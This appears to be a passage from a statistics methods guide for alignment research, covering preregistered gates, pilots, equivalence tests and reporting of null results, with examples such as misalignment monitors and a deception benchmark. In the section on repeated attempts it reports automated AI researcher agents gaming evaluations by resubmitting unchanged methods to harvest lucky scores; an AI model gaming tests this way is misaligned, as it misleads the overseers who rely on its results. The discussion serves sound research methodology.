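The observer could be steady and still fail because the solutions were nearly tied, so even a tiny change in their probabilities would reorder them. In about 84% of the tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, which left little to rank. The smallest gap between neighbouring probabilities was typically 0.0000000003, and 12 of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties.

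The 0.90 threshold was also stricter than it looks. With four untied solutions, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, and no value in between is possible. Without ties, the observer could therefore pass only by reproducing the exact order in more than half the groups.

More data would not have helped. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version that averaged up to 500 yes-or-no answers for each measurement and needed 748,000 calls, and it passed in none of 500 simulations.

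The second gate required 99 of 100 rankings to match the next day. The original version also allowed a pass based on how far the observer's probabilities moved. When Zhu and Zhang replaced the observer with a judge that returned only rankings, the exact match became the only criterion.

This judge agreed with itself only about 80% of the time, even within a day. At that rate, the chance of passing the gate, which required at least 99 matches in 100, is about one in 200 million. Even a judge with a true agreement rate of 99% would fail 26% of the time, and a judge would need a true rate of about 99.5% to pass 90% of the time.

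The engineering checks gave no warning, since every request in both runs went through and every reply was valid. Zhu and Zhang attribute the failures partly to having fixed both thresholds without first measuring the quantities in a pilot.

### Pilot, simulate, freeze

They now recommend three steps. The researcher first runs a pilot to measure the instrument's noise and the size of the differences it must resolve. The researcher then simulates how often the proposed gate would pass a healthy instrument and a degraded one. The threshold is frozen only if the healthy instrument passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%. The thousand calls that revealed the judge's 80% agreement cost about 3 yuan, but by then the two campaigns had already attempted 52,988 requests.

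If they had applied this to the next-day gate, the gate could have detected a deterioration in the judge. If a healthy judge repeats 80% of its rankings, a threshold of 75 matches out of 100 would pass it 91% of the time, but would pass a judge whose agreement had dropped to 68% only about 8% of the time.

But this gate would not show that 80% agreement is good enough. If the researcher defines a healthy instrument as one that behaves as it did in the pilot, even a poor instrument can pass. The definition has to be based on what the experiment requires of the instrument. If the experiment requires exact rankings and the judge repeats only 80% of them, the researcher should conclude from the pilot that the judge is unsuitable as it stands.

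The researcher may be able to improve the measurement instead of lowering the threshold. Zhu and Zhang simulated calling a judge several times to rank the solutions and combining the rankings. Two combined rankings were identical 98% of the time when each used five calls, and 99.9% of the time when each used nine. Zhu and Zhang conclude that a gate on the full ranking becomes passable at five to nine calls. Five is too few for the original threshold of 99 out of 100, because 98% agreement would give only a 40% chance of passing. Nine calls would give a chance of more than 99%.

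A pilot also has to measure the noise that will limit the result. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained models on the same problems written in two incompatible but correct conventions to test whether the order of the training data decides which convention the model adopts. With the usual decaying learning rate, the orderings that alternated between the conventions gave similar results. Chen warns that the design could not have detected differences this small, however many answers were collected. Each ordering had only three training runs, and results varied about as much between runs with the same ordering as between different orderings.

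Three mechanisms that Chen registered in advance failed their tests, a positive control (a case included because its result should be predictable) gave the opposite of the expected result, and a second base model did not meet the criterion registered for the main pattern. These failures are informative because Chen published the thresholds used to judge them.

### Narrow passes

A gate's result is pass or fail, but a narrow pass is much weaker evidence than a clear one. Aamir and Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, searched language models' internal activity for a pattern that marks when a model is about to drop a correct answer because the user objects. Their gate used the AUROC, the probability that the pattern scores a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm. The AUROC had to be at least 0.70, where chance gives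 0.50, and had to exceed the average from 20 shuffles of the outcome labels by two standard deviations.

The pattern in Qwen2.5-7B passed the gate with 0.778, and removing it reduced how often the model abandoned correct answers by 4.8 percentage points (interval 1.2 to 8.3). The pattern in Llama-3.1-8B barely passed, with 0.710, and removing it had no detectable effect. Removing a pattern that had failed the gate in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also had no detectable effect. Aamir and Adil conclude that the margin by which a pattern passes predicts whether the model uses it.

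This is plausible, but three models are little evidence for it. The estimated effect was a fall of 2.1 points for the pattern that failed and a rise of 1.4 points for the one that barely passed. The failed pattern was therefore closer to the strong one, and those two differ by only about one standard error.

Their judge also passed its check narrowly. They required a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of at least 0.70 between the judge and a human annotator. On 200 episodes it was 0.707, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.79. Two more disagreements would have put it below the threshold. A judge whose true kappa is exactly 0.70 would pass about half the time, so the result doesn't show that the true kappa is above 0.70. A team that needs that assurance should require the lower end of the interval to be above 0.70, and collect enough labels for a good judge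 to pass.

### The 6% gate for dangerous checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues set their threshold for a dangerous checkpoint at a 6% misalignment rate, between 1.4% and 8%. They describe 1.4%, or one misaligned answer in 72, as the noise floor of the original model, and they consider misalignment noticeable in the model's behaviour at 8%.

If all 72 answers can be scored, a checkpoint gets the dangerous label when at least five are misaligned, but exclusions lower that number. Nghiem and colleagues chose learning rates with the aim of losing about 20% of answers at the last checkpoint. That would leave 58 answers, and four misaligned ones would be enough for the label. The table shows how often a checkpoint would get the label, assuming that all questions are equally likely to provoke a misaligned answer.

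| True misalignment rate | 72 scorable answers, 5 needed | 58 scorable answers, 4 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 6% | 44% | 46% |
| 8% | 69% | 69% |
| 11% | 91% | 89% |

The gate almost never labels a checkpoint dangerous if the checkpoint's true rate is 1.4%, but it misses about three in ten checkpoints whose true rate is 8%. With 72 scorable answers, repeated tests would give a checkpoint the same label at least 90% of the time only if its true rate is below about 3.4% or above about 10.8%.

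Lowering the threshold to three misaligned answers out of 72 would separate the two reference rates better, flagging 93% of checkpoints with a rate of 8% and only 8% of those with a rate of 1.4%. But each training run has 13 checkpoints. If a model stayed at 1.4% throughout, the three-answer threshold would raise at least one false alarm in 66% of runs, compared with 4% for the five-answer threshold. Which threshold is better depends on whether the decision concerns one checkpoint or a whole run, and on the consequences of a false alarm.

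Nghiem and colleagues did consider the consequences of errors, but for a different instrument, a monitor that predicts the dangerous label from a model's internal activity without generating answers. They chose the threshold on calibration data, using a score that rewards correct alarms more than it penalises missed ones. A threshold of 5% scored best, but 6% scored almost as well and led to far fewer misses. Raising the threshold can reduce misses without improving the monitor, because borderline checkpoints stop counting as dangerous. The 6% threshold is therefore a reasonable definition for testing the monitor, but these results are not evidence that danger begins at 6%.

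The exact threshold probably mattered little for the main results. On three new datasets, the monitor disagreed with the label at only 9 of 468 checkpoints. If many checkpoints had true rates near 6%, their labels would have been nearly random, and no monitor could have matched them so often. In a separate experiment with dangerous and harmless versions of the same training data, final rates averaged 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerous versions and at most 0.5% for the harmless ones, so any threshold between 0.5% and 7.4% separates those averages.

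Borderline cases still occur. In that experiment, the monitor missed six dangerous checkpoints, with measured rates from 6.06% to 8.33%. Four misaligned answers out of 66 would give the lowest rate. With one fewer, that checkpoint would have been labelled safe, so some of these misses may be errors in the label rather than the monitor.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash rescored the answers, each of the 36 training runs kept its label of dangerous or safe. This is good evidence that the labels don't depend on the judge, but it can't show whether a new sample of answers would give the same labels, because both judges scored the same answers.

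### Two conditions and six harmless fine-tunes

*Alignment Forecasting* counts fine-tuning as a cause of misalignment only if the shift in misbehaviour is consistent across questions and larger than a floor set by harmless fine-tuning of the same model. The benchmark measures each type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, with 200 multiple-choice questions asked 20 times each. A shift counts as consistent if it gives a *p*-value below 0.05 on a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes on individual questions by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases.

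The floor and the significance test each cover a weakness of the other. With 4,000 answers before fine-tuning and 4,000 after it, the test can detect a change of roughly 2 percentage points if the misalignment rate is about 10% on every question. Harmless training might easily cause a change of that size, and the floor prevents it from counting. The significance test prevents a large change on a few questions from passing as a general one. The test would be a poor gate by itself because the benchmark covers more than 5,000 combinations of model, dataset and misbehaviour, and about 250 of them would have a *p*-value below 0.05 even if nothing had changed.

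The benchmark has six harmless question-and-answer datasets, on astronomy, geography, law, music theory, education and health. Fine-tuning on each dataset gives one shift, and a natural floor is the mean of the six shifts plus *K* standard deviations. The table shows how often a seventh harmless fine-tune would exceed that floor if the shifts are normally distributed.

| *K* | Mean and spread known exactly | Mean and spread estimated from six |
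|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Six fine-tunes can support a false alarm rate of about 5%, which requires a *K* of 2.2. A rate of 1% requires a *K* of 3.6, so only much larger shifts would count.

These rates are averages over many possible sets of six. A single set fixes the floor for every later comparison with that model, and some sets give a floor that is far too low. With *K* = 2, the actual false alarm rate would exceed 10% for about one model in five.

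Six harmless fine-tunes are too few to check whether their shifts are normally distributed. Without that assumption, the researcher can use the largest of the six shifts as the floor, but a seventh harmless fine-tune would have a one-in-seven chance of exceeding it. Aamir and Adil found that a threshold based on the standard deviation worked when they scanned about thirty layers of a model but rejected real signals when they scanned hundreds of smaller components. The shuffled results for those components included more extreme values than a normal distribution would, which inflated the standard deviation and therefore the threshold.

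A team could pool the shifts for all 16 types of misbehaviour, which turns six fine-tunes into 96 numbers, but those numbers may not be independent because a fine-tune that makes a model generally careless may move several types at once. If 30% of the variance lay between fine-tunes, the 96 numbers would give about as much information as 17 independent ones. A single noise floor for all 16 types would also be too low for those that fluctuate a lot and too high for stable ones.

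The six datasets differ in subject but share a format, so their spread is weak evidence of how harmless conversations or instructions would shift the model. The benchmark also includes uncontaminated versions of two ordinary training collections. These could be used to test the floor, because few of the shifts they cause should exceed it.

A floor based on harmless drift does not measure how much a change matters. A model that drifts a lot gets a high floor, so a 6-point rise in deception might count as misalignment in a stable model but not in an unstable one, even though users of both would face the same increase. The rule suits a benchmark that tests whether particular data cause misalignment, but a company deciding whether to release the model needs a limit based on harm.

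### What a registration should state

A registration should describe the gate clearly enough that someone else can apply it without asking the researcher for clarification. The table gives an example for the headroom gate.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Test the remedy on this organism, or train another organism |
| Measure | Control's average alignment score minus the organism's |
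| Models and judge | Exact versions of both models and the judge, temperature 1, both arms in the same session |
| Sample | The same eight questions, six answers to each per arm |
| Unusable answers | Excluded if coherence is 50 or below; no decision if an arm loses more than four |
| Threshold | Pass at 18.75 points or more |
| Ground | The remedy test needs 25 points; 12.5 is too little |
| Pilot | Answers vary by 20 points within a question, from 80 answers not used in the gate |
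| Operating characteristic | Passes 94% of organisms with 25 points and 6% of those with 12.5 |
| After the gate | New baseline answers after a pass; a stated limit on further attempts after a failure |

The entry on unusable answers is needed because excluding answers changes the gate, as it does for the 6% rule. The threshold entry covers a result of exactly 18.75. If a gate is based on a count, the registration should give the number of answers as well as the percentage, so that nobody has to work out whether 6% of 66 answers means three or four.

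The ground for the threshold and its operating characteristic are the entries most likely to be missing, and writing them down reveals an unreachable threshold before it causes problems. Zhu and Zhang recommend publishing the simulation's code and random seed with the pass rates, and explaining why the measure matches the claim. A gate on all ten places can needlessly stop a study that will use only the judge's first choice, while a gate on the first place is too lenient for a study that will use the whole ranking.

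Researchers who register a predicted result as well as a threshold can later check whether they understood the experiment. Kaplan wrote a prediction for every method into his analysis code before generating any answers. Based on earlier measurements, he expected two damaging methods to lower quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points, but both lowered it by about twice as much. The gate would have caught them either way, but the error showed that his earlier figures did not carry over to a new sampling method and harder problems.

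If a plan has to change, the registration should record when and why. Aamir and Adil lowered one acceptance threshold from 0.99 to 0.97 before collecting any data. The measured value was 1.0000, so the change made no difference, but readers can verify that only because the paper reports both thresholds and shows that the change came before the data. They also used 200 shuffles in one analysis instead of the planned 20, and explained that this made the threshold stricter. If researchers change the plan after they know the result, the original verdict still stands and they have to report it next to the new one.

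## What can be said after a failed gate or a null result

Suppose the researcher in the running example tests another treatment, and the average alignment score rises from 71 to 73. This 2-point rise is far below the noise floor of 8.8 points, and the *p*-value is 0.65. The result does not show that the treatment had no effect, because the 95% interval for the true change runs from −6.8 to 10.8 points. The treatment may have helped considerably or done some harm.

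### Four outcomes and the wording each allows

| Outcome | Example | Wording it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Effect found | A gain of 12 points, 95% interval 3 to 21 | "The remedy raised the average score on these questions." |
| Effect bounded as small | A gain of 1 point with 400 answers per arm, 90% interval −1.3 to 3.3 | "Any change is smaller than 5 points." |
| Inconclusive | A gain of 2 points with 40 answers per arm, 90% interval −5.4 to 9.4 | "The study could not tell whether the remedy works." |
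| Not run | Measured headroom of 14 points, when the gate required 19.3 | "We did not test the remedy." |

The first two outcomes can occur together. With 1,600 answers per arm, a gain of 2 points would have a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4, so the effect would be both statistically significant and smaller than 5 points.

An effect in the direction opposite to the one predicted allows stronger wording than a null result. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Pinto measured how strong the steering had to be in ordinary chat and when the model worked as an agent with tools. He had registered a prediction that one new model, Gemma-3-12B, would need stronger steering as an agent. It needed much weaker steering, with an interval far from zero, and he reports the prediction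 as refuted. If the interval had included zero, he could have said only that the data did not support the prediction.

Inconclusive results are easy to misreport, because a large *p*-value can mean either that the effect is absent or that the data are poor. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it invent more citations. In the full data, asking these assistants for citations greatly increased fabrication. In one check, he estimated this effect using only the answers that his judge had scored during one stretch of the work. The estimated odds of fabrication were 9.1 times as high with the request, but the 95% interval for that ratio ran from below a thousandth to above a billion. He warns that reading such a result as a vanishing effect "would be exactly backwards".

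When a gate stops an experiment, the hypothesis is untested. Pinto had planned to edit the instructions that frame the agent's work, to test whether those instructions cause the shift in the strength needed. A preliminary check produced no usable measurement in any of six configurations, so his planning software blocked the experiment. He therefore makes no claim about what causes the shift.

A pilot gate also changes what a summary of the remaining tests means. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) looked for proof that a model's stated probabilities are wrong, using only contradictions between its answers to related questions. He planned to test four models on two data sets. One of the eight pairs missed the registered pilot criterion, so he collected no confirmation data for it. The other seven all gave positive results, from 0.029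 to 0.194. A summary can say that all seven confirmatory tests were positive, but not that the method worked on every pair or that it failed on one, because the eighth pair had no confirmatory test. Kato also interprets a result of zero as "not refuted", because a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

### Showing that a difference is small

In *equivalence testing*, the null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter, rather than the usual one that there is no difference. Rejecting it is evidence that any difference is too small to matter.

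The researcher first states the smallest effect of interest, say 5 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true change of −5 or lower and one of +5 or higher. Each test uses the 5% level, and the researcher claims equivalence only if both succeed. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end corresponds to one test at the 5% level.

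For the 2-point rise, the difference has a standard error of 4.47 points, so the 90% interval is

2 ± 1.645 × 4.47 = −5.4 to 9.4.

Both tests fail, with *p*-values of 0.06 for the lower limit and 0.25 for the upper one. If the model organism has 25 points of headroom, the interval is consistent with the remedy having removed up to 38% of the misalignment.

Some claims depend on only one end of the interval. To claim that a software update has not lowered alignment by more than 5 points, a researcher needs the lower end to be above −5, and the upper end doesn't matter. Here the lower end is −5.4, so even this weaker claim is narrowly unsupported.

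With 40 answers per arm, no result could have shown equivalence at a 5-point margin. The interval extends 7.4 points on either side of the observed difference, so it would reach beyond the margin even if the two averages were identical. The table gives the number of answers needed.

| Aim, with a 5-point margin | Answers per arm |
|---|---|
| Equivalence is possible, if the averages happen to be identical | 87 |
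| 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero | 275 |
| 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is 2 points | 550 |

Researchers who expect a null result have to plan for it. Calculating the minimum detectable difference doesn't replace the interval, because it gives the smallest difference the design could reliably detect, not the differences the data have ruled out.

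Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, a team that sees an interval from −5.4 to 9.4 could declare that only changes above 10 points matter and then claim equivalence. Kaplan avoided this in his study of inference methods by fixing the 0.3-point margin before the main run. In his later study of drift, he used reference margins of 5 percentage points for aligned rates and 0.3 points for graded scores. He states that he fixed neither before the measurements, although he had treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments.

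He makes up for this by also defining an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For the 2-point rise, the bound is 9.4 points. Readers can compare this number with the smallest change they care about, whether 3 points or 15, regardless of the margin the researcher preferred.

Kaplan's data contain both kinds of null result. With reasoning on, he compared seven models fine-tuned on data containing 1% to 75% harmful advice with a model fine-tuned on correct advice. None showed a detectable shift in self-interest, and the 95% intervals all lay between −4.7 and +2.6 points, within a 5-point margin. With reasoning off, the 25% model scored 4.7 points below its control. The minimum detectable difference for that comparison was 8 points, which implies a 90% interval from about −9.4 to 0. Taken alone, that result is inconclusive, but the much larger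 drops at 50% and 75% make a small real drop more likely than none.

The seven small results also have a weakness, because the models and their control ran on different server instances, which can differ by up to about 3 points. The second 75% fine-tune, trained with a new seed, shifted by −2.3 points, and its 90% interval reaches −4.4. If differences between servers add a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval reaches −5.5 and the model no longer counts as equivalent. In any case, the claim of equivalence would not extend to the same models with reasoning switched off.

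### Near misses

If a headroom gate requires 19.3 points and an organism's measured headroom is 19.0, the organism fails. The team should not round the result up, but it also should not describe the organism as unsuitable, because the 95% interval for its true headroom runs from 10 to 28 points. A measurement of 19.0 is almost as likely if the true headroom is 25 points, which the next experiment needs, as if it is 12.5, which is too little, so it is very weak evidence either way. The team can report that the organism narrowly failed the gate, with a measured headroom of 19.0 points.

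Enforcing a gate after a near miss can mean dropping a study's most impressive number. In one analysis, Pinto compared two ways of obtaining the steering vector at several levels of effect. He accepted an estimate only if at most 10% of resampled data sets failed to give a usable value. At the highest level 11.95% failed, so he excluded that estimate. The contrast between the two vectors would have been −6.7 there, compared with −5.1 at the highest level that passed. Because the size of the contrast depended so heavily on the cut-off, he based his finding on its direction, which was the same at every accepted level, and on how it grew from level to level. He also reported the excluded value.

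A team that expects near misses can register in advance how it will handle them. In the headroom example, the rule might allow one fresh measurement if the first falls less than 2 points short, and the second result would then decide. An organism with 25 points of headroom would pass 95% of the time instead of 90%, and one with 12.5 points would pass 6.9% of the time instead of 6.4%. The rule is worthwhile, but only because it allows a single repeat and defines beforehand when it applies.

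### Repeated attempts at a gate

Without such a limit, each repeat gives an unsuitable organism another chance to pass the gate. One that passes 6.4% of the time has an 18% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 48% chance in ten. If the team instead trains three different unsuitable organisms and tests each once, the chance that at least one passes is also 18%.

AI agents have already exploited this weakness. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs of the automated researchers they had built to invent training methods, and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. One of the main kinds of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Each score is a genuine measurement, but keeping only the highest biases the result. A person who reruns an evaluation after a disappointing result and reports only the rerun introduces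 the same bias.

The same three measurements become useful if the team combines them. The table assumes 40 answers per arm in each attempt and a threshold of 19.3 points.

| Rule | Passes an organism with 12.5 points | Passes an organism with 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 6.4% | 90% |
| Three attempts, any pass counts | 18% | 99.9% |
| Three attempts, all answers pooled | 0.4% | 99% |

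Pooling works because it uses the unlucky answers as well as the lucky ones, but the number of attempts must be fixed in advance. If the team pools after each attempt and stops at the first favourable result, false alarms accumulate again. For example, testing for a difference at the 5% level after 40 answers per arm, and again after 80 if the first test finds nothing, raises the false alarm rate to 8.3%.

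A *sequential design* allows such early looks and raises the threshold to compensate. With two equally spaced looks, Pocock's method requires 2.18 standard errors at each instead of 1.96. In the running example, the observed difference would have to exceed 9.7 points after 40 answers per arm or 6.9 points after 80. A single test at 80 answers would have required 6.2, so the option of stopping early raises the final threshold by 0.7 points.

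If a team can't say in advance how often it will look at the results, it can use an *anytime-valid* test, which keeps its error rate at every possible stopping point. Kato uses a version based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis, fixing each stake before seeing the next observation. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The team can therefore reject the hypothesis whenever the money reaches 20 units. This kind of test usually needs a larger sample than a fixed design.

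Naboulsi's study shows that an early look can mislead. His judge changed during the work, and he tested whether this affected some prompt conditions more than others. With 18,364 answers in the analysis, the *p*-value was 0.040, which would have counted as evidence of a problem, but it was 0.122 when the judging was complete. He reports both values.

### When a study departs from its plan

Naboulsi registered a prediction that assistant training would increase fabrication most on questions about real but obscure works. He planned to use 23 model checkpoints, which gave a 97.5% chance of detecting the effect he expected, above his registered minimum of 80%. He collected only twelve because he lacked computing power. He ran the main analysis, which did not show the predicted pattern, and only then noticed that he had never recorded the reduction. He recalculated the power for twelve checkpoints,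 using the registered effect size rather than the observed one, and got 73%. This was below the 80% gate, so he called the null result uninformative.

He then added three checkpoints from the original list, under a rule he had recorded before generating any of their answers. He had also committed to treating another null result, at adequate power, as evidence against the prediction. Power rose to 83%, and the pattern was again absent. The prediction required the odds of fabrication on obscure works, relative to well-known ones, to change by a factor above 1 with each further stage of training, but the estimated factor was 0.93 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.01).

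The interval for the effect is stronger evidence than the passed gate. It excludes an increase of more than about 1% in the odds per stage, which rules out any sizeable effect of the predicted kind in these models. The gate is weaker evidence because the new design's power may still have been below 80%. The estimate of 83% would have an interval from about 77% to 88% if it came from about 200 simulated experiments, the number that would produce the interval he gives for the earlier figure of 73%. At the stricter threshold that his correction for multiple comparisons can impose, power was only 69%.

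Enlarging a study after a null result and testing again raises the chance of a false positive, so a significant result from the larger sample would have needed a correction for the second test. The second result was also null, so none was needed. Naboulsi keeps the twelve-checkpoint analysis as the registered result and reports the larger one beside it.

A plan can also fail because it measures something that hardly ever happens. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with versions altered by deleting the internal direction that produces refusals. The original and altered models made 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall, and stated their confidence in each. Fafuła had registered the hypothesis that the altered models would make fewer low-confidence predictions (0.45 or less). At most 0.2% of predictions in any arm fell in that range.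 Gemma made no such predictions before or after the alteration. Qwen's share fell by 0.15 percentage points, which was statistically significant but negligible.

Fafuła reports the prediction as not confirmed. Qwen's average confidence still rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the null result does not show that the alteration left confidence unchanged. The registered measure had no headroom, which a small pilot would have revealed. After seeing the data, he raised the cut-off to 0.60. With this cut-off, Gemma's share of low-confidence predictions rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of what he had predicted. He labels this analysis exploratory, meaning that it suggests a hypothesis to test on new data.

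His plan also required a fixed list of words expressing doubt, but he didn't write it until after the run. He therefore downgraded the analysis to exploratory and published the results for several versions of the list. In Gemma's comments on its own predictions, the altered model used fewer words of explicit uncertainty, as predicted, but more words of doubt overall if the list included concessions such as "although". If he had reported only one of these lists, readers could not have known that the other reversed the result.

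### Enforcing a bad gate or repairing it

The case for strict enforcement is that researchers examine a gate much more critically when they fail it. If a team repairs only the gates it fails, its passes also mean little, because a failure would have led to a new gate. Zhu and Zhang accepted two failures for this reason, although their simulations showed that one of the gates was unreachable.

Enforcing a gate strictly can also waste a sound experiment, and it cannot make a badly chosen measure good. A team that always enforced Fafuła's cut-off of 0.45 would never learn how the alteration affects low-confidence predictions. But the original verdict and the next experiment are separate decisions, so a team can let the failure stand, explain why the gate was badly chosen, and apply a better one to data that were not used to design it. If the team can't get new data, it can still report the repaired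 analysis, labelled as exploratory, beside the registered one.

Repairs are more credible when their trigger is set in the original plan. Naboulsi's pipeline first looked up each citation in databases and accepted those it found as genuine. His plan required a formal amendment if more than 8% of these acceptances proved wrong. In a hand check of 20 acceptances, eight were wrong. Even the lower end of the 95% interval, 22%, was far above the limit. Before running the main analysis, he had the judge recheck the 6,852 accepted citations that could change a result.

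The repair favoured one of his hypotheses, that a request for citations causes more fabrication than a request for a longer answer. The difference was 12.6 percentage points under the original procedure and 28.4 under the repaired one. Because he reports both, readers can see that the conclusion holds without the repair but that the size of the effect depends heavily on it.

Pinto's main result, that some models need a stronger push as agents and others a weaker one, is more sensitive to such a choice. Only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, clearly needed a stronger push, by 1.01 units with an interval from 0.78 to 1.27. Two of his registrations called for leaving out doses too high to trust, but his main analysis kept them. Without those doses, the estimate is 1.35 with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero, so the evidence for shifts in both directions is inconclusive. Pinto discloses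 this, and summaries of the study should include this caveat.

An amendment can also remove the possibility of failure. Naboulsi's plan did not cover how to interpret a result in which asking for citations caused less fabrication than asking for length. When a pilot on another model suggested this result, he drafted a rule under which a positive, zero or negative difference would have been compatible with his thesis. Reviewers rejected it over two rounds, and the final version counted a difference of −5 points or lower as a loss. Pinto found a similar fault when he checked 299 registered decision rules against his analysis code. For two rules in a finished study, the code could not produce any of the registered verdicts. He wrote the missing code, and both predictions succeeded, but he notes that he had already seen the data.

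Naboulsi's list of amendments gives the date of each change, what changed and what evidence he had when he recorded it. The evidence matters most, because it shows whether a lowered threshold was a design decision made before any results existed or a possible rescue after a failure. For a repaired gate, readers also need the result under both the original and repaired rules, the number of attempts, and whether the team applied the repaired gate to new data. They can then apply the original rule themselves and judge how much of the claim depends on the repair.
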